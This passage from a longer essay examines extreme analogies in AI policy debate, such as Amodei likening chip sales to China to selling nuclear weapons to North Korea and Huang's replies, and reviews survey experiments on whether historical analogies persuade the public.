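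In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to empires because, she argues, they take resources that aren't theirs, exploit labour, control the production of knowledge and justify it all with a civilising mission. Her examples include Kenyan workers whom an OpenAI contractor paid less than about two dollars an hour to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. In an earlier series on "AI colonialism" for *MIT Technology Review*, she wrote that to say the industry was repeating colonial violence would diminish past traumas. Few people who use an extreme analogy state its limits so plainly. A critic can still object that clothing companies also buy cheap labour abroad, so Hao's case for the word "empire" has to rest on the other three features.

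Slavery analogies have been used to support quite different conclusions about AI. Writers who think AI systems may one day have interests of their own use them to condemn owning such systems. By contrast, "Robots Should Be Slaves", a 2010 chapter by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, argued that people own robots and are responsible for them, that engineers should not build robots to which we would owe anything, and that treating machines as persons dehumanises real people. Bryson meant "slave" as shorthand for a servant that is not a person. Many readers took this as a defence of slavery, and she later accepted that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history.

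### Comparisons against restriction

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will cost lives. He called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder".

Andreessen's murder analogy relies on somebody dying who would have lived if others had chosen differently, but that isn't enough to make a death murder. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up an application to sell thalidomide because she thought the safety evidence was too thin. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and Americans celebrated her. If it had been safe and saved lives, Andreessen's principle would make her a murderer for the same decision on the same evidence.

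The principle also counts against Andreessen. If the signatories of the 2023 statement are right about the danger, people who speed AI up will cause deaths that they could have prevented, which by his reasoning is also murder. It is true that delay leads to deaths, and that these deaths matter as much as deaths in an accident, but this is a much weaker claim. Regulators are prone to forget it because nobody can name the patients whom a late drug would have saved. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this the invisible graveyard. But these deaths have to be weighed against other harms, and calling delay "murder" implies that no weighing is needed.

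Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared limits on AI to a ban on printing. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he said that the Ottoman Empire had banned printing in Arabic for 200 years, partly to protect calligraphers, and asked whose jobs a ban on AI would protect. This comes close to likening an AI rule to an unrelated injustice, as the invented witness did by comparing licensing to literacy tests. But LeCun identifies the similarity he means, which is a guild using the state to keep out a rival technology.

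In "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?" (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz argued that the evidence for the famous Ottoman decrees banning printing is very weak and that later writers mostly copied the story from one another. Printing in Arabic script did come late to the empire, but that may have had other causes, such as weak demand. People who use an extreme analogy can usually rely on their listeners' shared judgment of the historical case, but here that judgment may be about a ban that never happened.

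People who warn about AI are sometimes called Luddites. In early 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who warned of an AI apocalypse. The word now commonly means someone who fears machines, but the historical Luddites were English textile workers who, from 1811, broke machines that factory owners were using to cut wages and replace skilled workers. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) treats the Luddites as a precedent worth admiring, so the insult now works only on listeners who hold the popular view of them.

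In private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, which *The Washington Post* reported from recordings, the investor Peter Thiel said that the Antichrist of our century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky. The analogy includes an ordinary prediction, that fear of catastrophe will lead people to accept a world government with total power. One could examine that prediction by looking at what governments have done with emergency powers, but the word "Antichrist" doesn't help with this.

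### Chips for China and bombs for North Korea

A recent dispute over graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train and run AI models, shows what happens when the other side answers such an analogy. Nvidia sells most of the world's best GPUs. Weeks before the World Economic Forum met at Davos in January 2026, President Trump cleared Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

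At Davos, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told Bloomberg's editor-in-chief that selling advanced AI chips to China was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). TechRadar also quoted the end of his sentence, "and bragging that Boeing made the casings".

Amodei's argument depends on the clause about Boeing. In another session at Davos, the moderator asked him about the administration's reasoning that selling chips to China would bind it into American supply chains. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he replies that this might make sense for something like telecoms, but that AI is too significant. He then imagines selling North Korea nuclear weapons and calling it a win for the US because Boeing made the cases. He adds that the analogy "should just make clear how I see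 this trade-off".

At its best, the remark is a reductio ad absurdum. If "the product is American and an American company profits" were a sufficient reason to sell something to an adversary, it would justify selling warheads. But the administration presumably thinks only that American hardware is a benefit worth having when the risk is tolerable. The comparison works against that view only if the risk from chips is intolerable, which Amodei assumes. Without the detail about the casings, "like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" gives the audience only that assumption.

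A less extreme analogy would have worked almost as well. The United States already refuses to sell weapons to China. If it sold China fighter jets and boasted that General Electric made the engines, the boast would be just as silly, and nobody would need to decide whether a chip is like a hydrogen bomb.

Amodei's North Korea analogy conveys his fear of a weapon in Chinese hands, but not his main reason for opposing chip sales to China, which is to gain time. He told the Davos audience that he would like AI to develop more slowly, but that American companies can't slow down while China builds the same technology at a similar pace. If China couldn't get the chips, he said, the race would be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the two of them could work something out.

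Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the comparison that spring in a talk to Stanford students, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his children and the people he loves. "But I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody," he said. "So that analogy is stupid."

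Huang's argument relies on ordinary people using chips safely and benefiting from them. This is a real difference between chips and warheads, as it is between model weights and bomb designs, and it limits what Amodei's comparison can show. No price would justify selling warheads to North Korea, but deciding whether to sell chips requires weighing the benefits against the harm.

But it doesn't follow that governments should leave the sales alone. Parents give children cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, and US law still limits how much of it a customer can buy, because people make methamphetamine from it. The dispute was about data-centre chips, sold by the tens of thousands to companies in a rival state, but Huang used "Nvidia GPUs" to cover both these and the card in a teenager's gaming computer. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article proposed a better scale, in which a single GPU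 is "like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory". The percentage is a guess, but the idea is sound, because any danger depends on how many chips a buyer can put together.

### The longer argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast

Huang had a harder time when Dwarkesh Patel put the same comparison to him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026. Huang called it "lunacy". Patel then offered a closer analogy: like enriched uranium, computing power has good and bad uses, and the US doesn't want to send enriched uranium abroad. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and "illogical". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complained that Huang offered name-calling instead of an argument. That is fair to those few lines, but over the next several minutes Huang gave two arguments that both deserve an answer.

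One of Huang's objections was that the reasoning would cover too much: "You might as well say it to electricity." This raises the fourth critical question, about counterexamples. AI needs electricity and ordinary memory chips as much as it needs GPUs, and nobody calls those weapons. Patel replied that the US does restrict exports of the equipment for making the most advanced memory. So the restrictions must depend on something more than whether a product is an input to AI. The principle might be that the input is scarce in China and the US can withhold it, which is true of the best GPUs but, as Huang stressed, not of electricity.

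The other reply was that China doesn't need the sales: "It's a chip that they can make themselves." This fails as a reply to Amodei because what matters is how much the sale adds to what the buyer would have anyway, a point neither man raised. North Korea can make its own nuclear weapons and has tested them since 2006, but nobody thinks this makes it all right to sell it more.

Patel and Huang did discuss the quantities involved. Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth of the computing power that the US can, and said that Huawei's 910C chip had between a third and a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200. Huang answered that Chinese companies use twice as many chips, that energy is so plentiful there that they can run inefficient ones, and that China had already passed the level of computing that worried Patel. He also said that the US had a hundred times as much computing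 as anywhere else. If that is roughly right, extra chips would very likely matter to China. Patel was worried about models like Anthropic's Mythos, which could find security holes in software. Anthropic had held it back for a month so that American companies could repair theirs. Patel thought it better that American companies get such models first, and that a rival have the chips to run a thousand copies rather than a million.

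Patel's uranium comparison is also flawed, though the flaw weakens his case less than Huang supposed. Countries do export enriched uranium. Power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, which suppliers ship under inspection, while weapons usually need around 90 per cent. Another reader of the Tom's Hardware article made much the same point. The analogy therefore supports selling weaker chips under licence and keeping back the strongest, which is roughly what Huang described when he said that the US would have Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest design. But Huang had also argued that enough weak chips together can do the work of strong ones. If so, limiting the quality of each chip does little without also limiting the number, and low-enriched uranium is a poor analogy for chips.

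Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories. Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check each man's figures, but they don't affect whether the analogy holds.

### Did Huang use the same analogy himself?

In December 2025, four months before he called the bomb comparison lunacy, Huang likened the push for AI leadership to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, according to CoinDesk's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Tells Joe Rogan AI Race Is Real* (2025). TechSpot reported that he had "compared" the AI race to the Cold War and the Manhattan Project. This looks hypocritical given his later remarks.

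The conversation itself was milder. In the translated, non-verbatim transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang's 10,000-Word Interview* (2025), the podcaster Joe Rogan asks about a race to some tipping point in AI, and Huang answers that countries have been in technology races since the Industrial Revolution. Rogan then brings up the Manhattan Project. Huang goes back to steam power before listing the Second World War, the Manhattan Project and the Cold War as earlier races. On this account, they resemble AI because countries were competing for a technological lead. Huang was not saying that a GPU is like a bomb, so the charge of hypocrisy is unfounded.

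He also said in the same answer that technology gives a country superpowers, including military ones, and that this race might be the most important yet. That concedes something to Amodei, because it is hard to believe this and still call a military comparison lunacy, even if one thinks selling chips to China is wise.

### What followed

Journalists repeated the nuclear weapons comparison and mostly left out the rest of what Amodei said. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that he had "equated" the decision with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, though he had said "a bit like". Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) opened with his comparison of AI chips to nuclear weapons. Grant Harvey's *Anthropic CEO* (2026), in eWeek, called the comparison the headline-grabber of three interviews Amodei gave at Davos. The remark attracted attention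 and was still shaping interviews with Huang months later. It was also easy for Huang to answer, because he could tell students about his children and their graphics cards without discussing how much computing power China has.

By November the Commerce Department had approved licences to sell 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked for, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent. It was unclear how many of the chips had reached China.

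Congress then began to move the other way. In late October White House officials sent congressional staff comments on possible new export controls, as The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache* reported. On 12 November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a consensus was growing for limits. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described at least four bills, including one to give Congress more power over exports and one to make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. Reuters connected the push with allegations involving Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. We can't tell from the order of events whether Amodei's remark contributed, especially when a scandal offers a more obvious cause.

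Huang and Amodei had not changed each other's minds. In early December, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that Huang warned restrictions would help Huawei build a protected market, and that Amodei still opposed selling powerful chips or the machines that make them.

### Should people argue about AI by analogy at all?

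Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, thinks most analogies about AI risk do harm. In "Against most AI risk analogies" (January 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, he collected examples from people worried about AI. Hinton had compared an AI takeover to nuclear war, in which everyone loses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had suggested the analogy of an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it escapes. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had compared the problem to predicting how octopuses would behave before they existed, when we could study only their ancestors.

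Barnett objects when speakers offer such analogies as arguments, or listeners take them that way, though he doesn't say they are always useless. Comparing AI to an octopus gives the audience a detailed picture of an alien mind, which feels like a model of how AI works even though nobody has shown that AI works like that. He also objects that speakers pick the animal that suggests their conclusion. A golden retriever would be at least as good a comparison, since people have bred dogs for thousands of years to be friendly to them and companies train their models to be helpful. The choice of animal therefore teaches us nothing about AI. Barnett would rather people described the AI systems in question and argued from that.

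Commenters replied that this is a standard for specialists. Most voters and legislators will never read a paper on how models generalise from their training, and an analogy may be the only way to give them a rough idea of the problem. People who have never thought about AI risk also already have a comparison in mind, usually that AI is a tool like any other, and that comparison misleads too. An advocate who points out that tools don't make plans, and compares AI to an employee instead, is replacing one analogy with a better one.

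Barnett and his critics are both partly right, because they have different uses of analogy in mind. Barnett's case is strong against analogies that use an animal or an alien to predict how an AI will behave. He has much less to say against a reductio. Amodei's line about Boeing made no prediction about AI, and its listeners needed no theory of how models behave to see that an American casing doesn't excuse a sale. A reductio is also strongest when its source case is vivid, and extreme cases are the most vivid. The exchange between Patel and Huang gives Barnett some support, since they made the most progress when they dropped uranium and argued about how many chips China can make. But it also supports his critics, because the uranium comparison is how a general audience came to hear about chip production at all.

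In "AI is Like…" (2023), a report for what is now the Institute for Law & AI, the lawyer and researcher Matthijs Maas catalogued 55 ways of describing AI. He sorted them into five groups, covering what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what it does to society. They include brains, black boxes, aliens, tools, slaves, weapons, electricity and pollution. Most are not extreme, and people hardly notice using them. Each one makes certain rules seem more fitting. If AI is a weapon, the defence ministry and arms-control treaties seem relevant. If it is electricity, the state should make sure everyone has it, and if it is a pollutant, the companies should pay for the damage.

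Maas worries about analogies that nobody examines, especially those that get into law, though he doesn't want people to give up analogies altogether. A bad analogy in a debate lasts until somebody answers it, but a judge or official who adopts one uses it to decide which existing body of law applies. Later decisions build on that one, so a great deal depends on the analogy by the time it looks wrong.

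Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside weapons, so companies made deliberately weak versions to sell abroad. The government relaxed the rules a few years later, but the weak versions stayed in software all over the world. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites, including American ones, into using the weak encryption.

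Judges have begun to use analogies for AI as well. In June 2025, ruling in a case authors had brought against Anthropic, federal judge William Alsup wrote that their complaint was no different from a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child who learns to write from books does not become a product that one person can use to produce countless competing works. The schoolchildren analogy is mild and caused no offence, but it could outlast more extreme analogies and shape AI law for decades if higher courts adopt it.

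## Do historical analogies win support for a policy?

Unlike a judge, a president or campaigner who likes an analogy has to win over the public before acting on it. Political scientists have tested whether comparing a policy to a famous event, or to something familiar from everyday life, increases public support for it. They have mostly studied foreign policy and government spending, and most of the comparisons they tested are milder than slavery or the Holocaust.

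### A president who cites Munich

Blair and colleagues ran the most thorough test, with three survey experiments on 4,444 American adults in 2023 and 2024. Each scenario was an invented crisis set in 2030, and only some of the respondents to each one read the president's historical comparison.

Besides the invasion of Taiwan, there were three other scenarios:

- China builds a military base in Panama. The president blockades it and cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when a US naval blockade helped to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.
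- Myanmar's Rohingya minority faces mass killing. The president sends forces to protect them and cites the war in Bosnia in the 1990s.
- Iran is close to a nuclear weapon. The president attacks its nuclear sites and cites Vietnam, or the Philippine–American War of 1899–1902, to explain why he isn't trying to overthrow the government.

Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the president had chosen the best strategy. The 7.4-percentage-point gain in the share who thought so amounts to a modest 0.2 points on that scale. In the experiment on Taiwan and Panama, reading an analogy raised the rating by 0.19 points, while respondents who were one step more hawkish on the researchers' scale rated the decision 0.31 points higher. The gain generally appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, and among both hawks and doves.

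The analogies also changed what people believed about the policy. The share who expected it to succeed rose by 7.8 points, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its costs rose by 5.8. Some of the lessons people drew were quite specific. The Cuban comparison made respondents more confident that a blockade would force China to dismantle the base, but no more confident that it would stop China from overtaking the United States. Munich was the only comparison that made people more likely to say the US had a moral obligation to intervene, probably because it brings the Nazis to mind. So many respondents already felt an obligation to protect the Rohingya that the Bosnian comparison could add little.

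The comparisons with Vietnam and the Philippines had no statistically significant effect. Blair and colleagues think the likely reason is that both wars show the danger of trying to topple a government, whereas the president was defending a limited strike. Someone who thinks about Vietnam might well conclude that the US shouldn't attack Iran at all. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test, but it is a sensible guess. The witness's remark about hydrogen bombs has the same weakness. A listener can agree that some model weights are as dangerous as bomb designs and still think this bill is a bad way to deal with them.

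The researchers expected a past failure to persuade better than a past success, because people generally give more weight to bad events than to good ones. They tested this with two versions of the Bosnian comparison, one about the lives that the intervention saved and one about the lives lost because it came so late, and found no evidence that the second persuaded better. They also expected a famous war to persuade better than an obscure one, but the evidence was mixed.

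The 14.2-point rise in ratings of the president is less impressive than it looks. Respondents rated the president's intelligence, competence and knowledge of history, and mentioning 1938 in itself shows some knowledge of history. In the Taiwan and Panama experiment, the rise came more from the ratings of intelligence and knowledge of history than from those of competence.

Still, a better opinion of the president may explain much of the gain in confidence. When the researchers held ratings of the president constant in the same experiment, the analogy's effect on the five-point scale fell from about 0.19 points to 0.07, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. When they instead held constant how likely people thought the policy was to succeed, the effect was 0.13. The causation could also run the other way, because people who like a decision may think better of the person who made it. But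 if historical analogies work largely by making the speaker look well informed, an analogy that makes the speaker look reckless should reduce support.

Nobody in these scenarios answered the president back. In a real dispute, opponents would have offered comparisons of their own.

### Where historical arguments rank

Respondents gave the Munich analogy about as much credit as expert advice. Blumenau and Lauderdale made a much wider comparison, of 14 kinds of argument. One was the appeal to history, which used evidence from past policy in the United Kingdom. Another was the comparison with other countries, which is also an argument from a better-known case because it describes how a policy turned out elsewhere.

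For each of the 12 issues, which included fracking, a sugar tax and the nuclear deterrent, the researchers wrote one argument of each kind in favour and one against, adapting speeches from Parliament where they could. In June 2019 the polling company YouGov showed 3,317 people four pairs of these arguments, each pair on a different issue. For each pair, people said which argument was more persuasive or that the two were about the same. Each argument appeared in about 79 of the 13,268 comparisons.

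The two arguments in a pair were always about the same issue, and any given pair came up only about three times on average. The researchers therefore used a variation on a method that statisticians devised for ranking competitors from a limited number of contests, much as chess ratings do. Each argument gets a number for its strength. Leaving ties aside, the rule is:

log [P(A beats B) ÷ P(B beats A)] = strength of A − strength of B

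If the two arguments are equally strong, the right-hand side is zero and each wins half the time. If A is stronger by 1, its odds of winning are about 2.7 to 1, so it wins about 73 per cent of the time. Beating a strong argument counts for more than beating a weak one. Arguments on different issues were never compared directly, but every issue had all 14 kinds of argument, so the researchers could still work out which kinds did best overall.

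The model then divides up each argument's strength:

strength = advantage of that side of the issue + average for that kind of argument + whatever is peculiar to this argument

The analysis has to account for which side of the issue an argument takes, because people tend to find arguments persuasive when they already agree with them. Otherwise, a weak argument for a popular policy would look strong. The average for each kind of argument then shows which kinds do best, and the remaining variation shows how much arguments of the same kind differ from one another.

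On average, appeals to history ranked tenth of the 14, comparisons with other countries seventh, and arguments about costs and benefits second. The researchers estimated a 98 per cent probability that appeals to expert authority are stronger than appeals to history, and a 99 per cent probability that appeals to history are stronger than metaphors.

None of the 14 kinds is an extreme analogy, and evidence from past British policy is sober. An extreme analogy probably sounds more like a mixture of the two kinds that came last: metaphors, some of them hyperbolic, and attacks on opponents' motives. The 24 metaphors performed about equally poorly.

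Comparisons with other countries varied greatly in persuasiveness. They were among the most persuasive arguments in the study when they supported nationalising the railways or taxing sugar, and among the weakest when they supported wider surveillance powers or closing large shops on Boxing Day. Their middling average is therefore of little use to a speaker, who would do better to ask whether there is a good comparison for their issue. The issue itself does seem to matter, because a kind of argument that worked well for one side tended to work fairly well for the other too.

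Different audiences mostly agreed about which arguments were strong, except across party lines. The correlation was 0.94 between people with and without degrees, but 0.46 between Conservative and Labour voters. An argument that impressed one party's voters still usually did better than average with the other's.

To test whether the arguments people called persuasive also changed minds, the researchers ran a second experiment in February 2020 on 6,600 new people. Everyone read a paragraph in favour of a policy and a paragraph against it, then said whether they were for or against. Some read the highest-rated arguments for the policy and the lowest-rated arguments against it, and others read the reverse. On all 12 issues, more people in the first group backed the policy. The difference was 19 percentage points for the sugar tax and about 7 on average.

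That average comes from changing the arguments on both sides, so replacing weak arguments with strong ones on only one side made a difference of about three and a half points. Since this is the gap between the best arguments and the worst, choosing a historical argument over another decent one probably makes a smaller difference. The experiment used only written arguments, though, and some kinds, perhaps including metaphor, may work better in a speech.

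### "Just like households"

Politicians use the household budget much as they use Munich, as a familiar case that shows what to do, though it is neither a historical event nor an atrocity. They say a government must live within its means, as a family does. One prominent explanation of why voters accept austerity (cuts in public spending to reduce a deficit) is that they think about government debt this way. Barnes and Hicks (2022), in *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?*, tested that explanation in Britain because they thought that if any analogy could change people's views on a policy, this one should.

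In August 2018 YouGov randomly assigned about 2,270 people to four groups. The first read nothing. The second read that governments should not spend more than they earn because borrowing leads to major financial difficulties. The third read the same text plus three sentences, each beginning "Just like households": governments have creditors who worry about repayment, they have a credit score that may be downgraded, and their debts can spiral out of control if they borrow too much. The fourth read those three points without the comparison to households. Everyone then rated how appropriate it was for the government to spend more than its income in a given year, from "never" to "always".

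Few experiments on analogy include the group needed to separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of the reasons that come with it.

Barnes and Hicks found no evidence that the household analogy changed what people thought about the budget. About 500 people in each group answered. Given the spread of their answers, the experiment had more than a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the five-point scale, the size of the gain for the president who cited history.

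The researchers also tried other ways of getting people to think about the likeness between government and household budgets. In a June 2018 survey, some respondents first read four comparisons, for example that government spending on the police is like a household buying a burglar alarm, and said how many they agreed with. People who agreed with more of them were more willing to accept the household analogy in general, so the questions evidently measured something real. But considering the comparisons did not increase support for balanced budgets.

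People who accept the analogy favour balanced budgets more than people who reject it. In a survey of 3,810 people in March 2019, Barnes and Hicks found that each extra point of agreement with the analogy, on a six-point scale, was associated with about 0.14 points more support for balancing the budget. Controlling for age, sex, class, income, housing, past votes and newspapers only reduced this to 0.12. Barnes and Hicks conclude that people who already support austerity take up the analogy afterwards to justify it, which would explain the link even if hearing the analogy doesn't change opinions.

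One part of the survey supports them. If people reason from their own finances to the government's, those who think families should avoid debt should think the same of the state, especially if they consider families a good guide to states. The survey did not show this pattern. On one measure of attitudes to household borrowing, accepting the analogy made no difference to the strength of the link between views of family debt and views of government debt. On another, the link was more than twice as strong among people who rejected the analogy outright as among people who accepted it completely.

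The analogy isn't producing the opinion, but the evidence doesn't quite prove that people choose the analogy to justify an opinion they already hold. A general distaste for debt could instead lead them both to favour balanced budgets and to agree when someone compares the government's budget to a household's.

### Why the results differ

Blair and colleagues found that analogies work and Barnes and Hicks found that one doesn't, but they got similar results where they made similar comparisons. The Munich analogy did not do detectably better than experts who gave the same warning about China. In Britain, adding the words "Just like households" to the same warnings about creditors and spiralling debt had no detectable effect. The 7.4-point gain came from comparing a president who gave a reason with one who gave none.

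The two teams also asked different questions. The American participants judged somebody else's decision, while the British participants gave their own view of government borrowing. It is easier to accept that a president has thought about a problem than to change your mind about debt. The household analogy can itself affect how people judge a politician. Participants in *Metaphorical Accounting* (2017) read identical information about the US federal budget, but some read that it was similar to a household's budget and others that it was different. Those who read that it was similar thought a presidential candidate's personal finances were more relevant, and a larger study found the same. So the analogy could hurt a candidate with credit card debts without changing people's opinion of the deficit.

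The issues also differed. Nobody had an opinion about an invented crisis in 2030, so the president's explanation was a large part of what respondents knew about it. British voters in 2018 had been arguing about austerity for eight years and must have heard the household budget analogy many times. Hearing it again could have no effect even if earlier exposure had persuaded people, and an experiment that starts in 2018 can't measure that earlier effect. This is the main weakness in choosing the household budget as the analogy most likely to succeed. It is familiar and so easy to understand, but the people it could persuade may already have been persuaded.

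Analogies can also affect opinion on domestic policy. Blair and colleagues cite an experiment by Barabas, Carter and Shan (2020) in which comparisons with other policies increased support for health care reform. Few voters have thought about licensing AI models, so a dispute over it is probably more like the crisis in Panama than like austerity.

### Which comes first, the analogy or the opinion?

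Politicians also seem to pick their analogies to suit their votes. Andrew Taylor and John Rourke (1995) studied the debate in Congress before the Gulf War, in which supporters of the war talked about Munich and opponents talked about Vietnam. They concluded that party and ideology explained how members voted, and that members mostly used the analogies to justify their choice.

In an experiment on police reform in Chile, Kai Thaler, Lisa Mueller and Eric Mosinger (2023) found that a comparison to Pinochet increased support only among people who already leaned toward reform. According to the summary of a GRIT Talks lecture, evidently on the same research, the experiment took place about a year after the protests had subsided, and speakers have to target such comparisons carefully. The summary also describes activists in Chile and Nicaragua who kept protesting partly because they saw their presidents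 and security forces as repeating the conduct of hated dictatorships.

Reading the comparison increased left-wing Chileans' support, so it did more than give them a justification for a view they already held. An analogy can strengthen a leaning even if it couldn't have created one. Chileans on the right may have been unmoved for a reason that has little to do with the police. Some of them still defend Pinochet's record, and people who don't condemn his rule won't think worse of something for resembling it.

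There is also evidence that policymakers sometimes start from an analogy and use it to choose a policy. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong examined how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers privately deliberated before the US sent large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. He argued that the Korean War shaped their choice. Korea suggested that American soldiers could save the South, but also that going too far against the North would bring in China, as it had in 1950. This helps to explain why they rejected both the harsher options and staying out, which a wish to look tough would not explain. Ernest May had argued in 1973 that policymakers often seize on the first comparison that comes to mind without checking whether it fits.

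The psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed in 1981 that a historical comparison can influence people without their noticing it. He gave political science students an invented crisis in which a small democracy, threatened by an aggressive neighbour, asks the US for help. Some versions contained trivial reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others contained reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Lyndon Johnson's secretary of state. Students who read the Second World War versions recommended a more forceful response than the other students did, but they didn't rate the crisis as any more similar to that war.

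Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen (2005) found that people who had read an analogy sometimes misremembered the conclusions it suggested as things they had read. A listener who makes this mistake can't check whether the comparison holds, because they don't remember that the conclusion came from one.

These effects are worrying, but they depend on people not noticing the analogy. A president who openly refers to Munich lets listeners ask whether Taiwan is like Czechoslovakia. Anyone who mentions Hitler or slavery can be fairly sure that the audience will notice and that some people will object.

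## Do comparisons with Nazism, the Holocaust or slavery change minds?

The results of two experiments involving Nazism and the Holocaust seem to conflict. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, students who read what the Nazis' local collaborators had believed became less friendly to the modern far right. In the United States, people who read a news story likening an African war to the Holocaust judged the war much the same as people who didn't see the comparison.

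### Flemish nationalists then and now

During the Second World War the Flemish National Union, a nationalist party, collaborated openly with the Nazis and helped them find and deport Belgian Jews. Flemish Interest, a modern far-right party in Flanders, campaigns against immigration, especially by Muslims. Social psychologists in Belgium and the Netherlands asked whether seeing a resemblance between the two parties puts people off the modern one.

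The researchers first surveyed 142 students, 97 in Flanders and 45 in the Netherlands, which also had wartime collaborators and has a far right today. Students who saw more similarity between the wartime and present-day parties were less likely to vote for the far right and more supportive of Muslims' right to wear headscarves and build mosques. That could be because people who already dislike the far right are more willing to compare it to the Nazis.

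The researchers ran an experiment on 92 trainee teachers in Flanders, nearly half of whom expected to vote for a right-wing party. Everyone read a short text about Nazi Germany which mentioned that the Flemish National Union had helped to deport Jews. One group also read the party's main positions. It wanted to protect Flemish workers from "fortune seekers and profiteers from abroad", and it thought foreign cultures were incompatible with Flemish culture. The other group instead read facts such as the date the war began and Belgium's lack of a central war museum. Flemish Interest is known for much the same positions as the Flemish National Union, but the researchers left Flemish Interest and Muslims out of the text.

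The students made the connection themselves. Those who had read the positions rated the resemblance between the wartime party and today's anti-immigrant parties at 4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 3.79 in the other group. They were also less opposed to Muslims' religious rights. They seemed less inclined to vote for Flemish Interest, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Their support for other parties didn't detectably change.

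The researchers think the comparison worked through moral disgust. They had asked whether the attitude of today's anti-immigrant parties towards Muslims was disgusting, objectionable or discriminating, and students who had read the positions agreed more. They estimate that reading the positions, by increasing this disgust, lowered the inclination to vote for the far right by 0.28 points out of seven and opposition to Muslim rights by 0.10. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect on voting could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.56 points.

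The mere mention of Nazis can't explain the result, because both groups read that Flemings had helped to deport Jews. The groups differed mainly in whether they learned what the collaborators had in common with a party on the ballot. But an experiment with about 46 people in each group can reliably detect only fairly large effects, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. Few of the students already supported the far right, so the result is weak evidence on whether a Nazi comparison can persuade the people it offends.

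### A war in Congo, with and without the word "genocide"

American officials have often behaved as if the word "genocide" could oblige them to act. In 1994, during the mass murder of Rwanda's Tutsis, a Pentagon discussion paper advised caution because a finding of genocide could commit the government to "actually 'do something'". Ten years later the House of Representatives and the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, declared that the killing in Darfur, Sudan, was genocide. Campaigners had pressed for the word because they thought it would create a duty to act, while their critics objected that it distorted the causes of the war. Powell said his finding required no new action.

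Valentino and Weinberg's *More than words?* tested whether such language moves the American public. In October 2009, YouGov showed a representative sample an invented news story, made to look like an Associated Press report, about a civil war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The two researchers' *Naming crimes*, published by OpenGlobalRights, describes the genocide part of the experiment, which had 300 participants. Everyone read that rebels from an ethnic minority had killed 20 police officers, that the government had responded with a crackdown on civilians, and that the Red Cross estimated 20,000 deaths in three months and feared hundreds of thousands more. In the story, the UN Secretary-General and a State Department spokesman deplored the violence and called for a response. One version had them describe it as the intentional killing of civilians, and the other as genocide.

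Reading the word raised the share of people who said the war should "definitely" be called genocide from 26 to 41 per cent. But those who had read it did not judge the war very differently. They were slightly more inclined to see the killers as evil and the victims as innocent, and to support various kinds of intervention. These differences were at most 0.3 points on a six-point scale, and none was statistically significant.

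Comparing the killing explicitly to the Holocaust had even less effect than the word "genocide". The share who thought the war should "probably" be compared to the Holocaust rose by about 10 percentage points, which was only weak evidence of a real change. Across the questions, answers in this group differed from those of the comparison group by 0.14 points on average, against 0.23 for the word "genocide". In an experiment of this size, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.11. The comparison didn't even persuade people to support less demanding measures such as freezing trade.

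### How far do the two results conflict?

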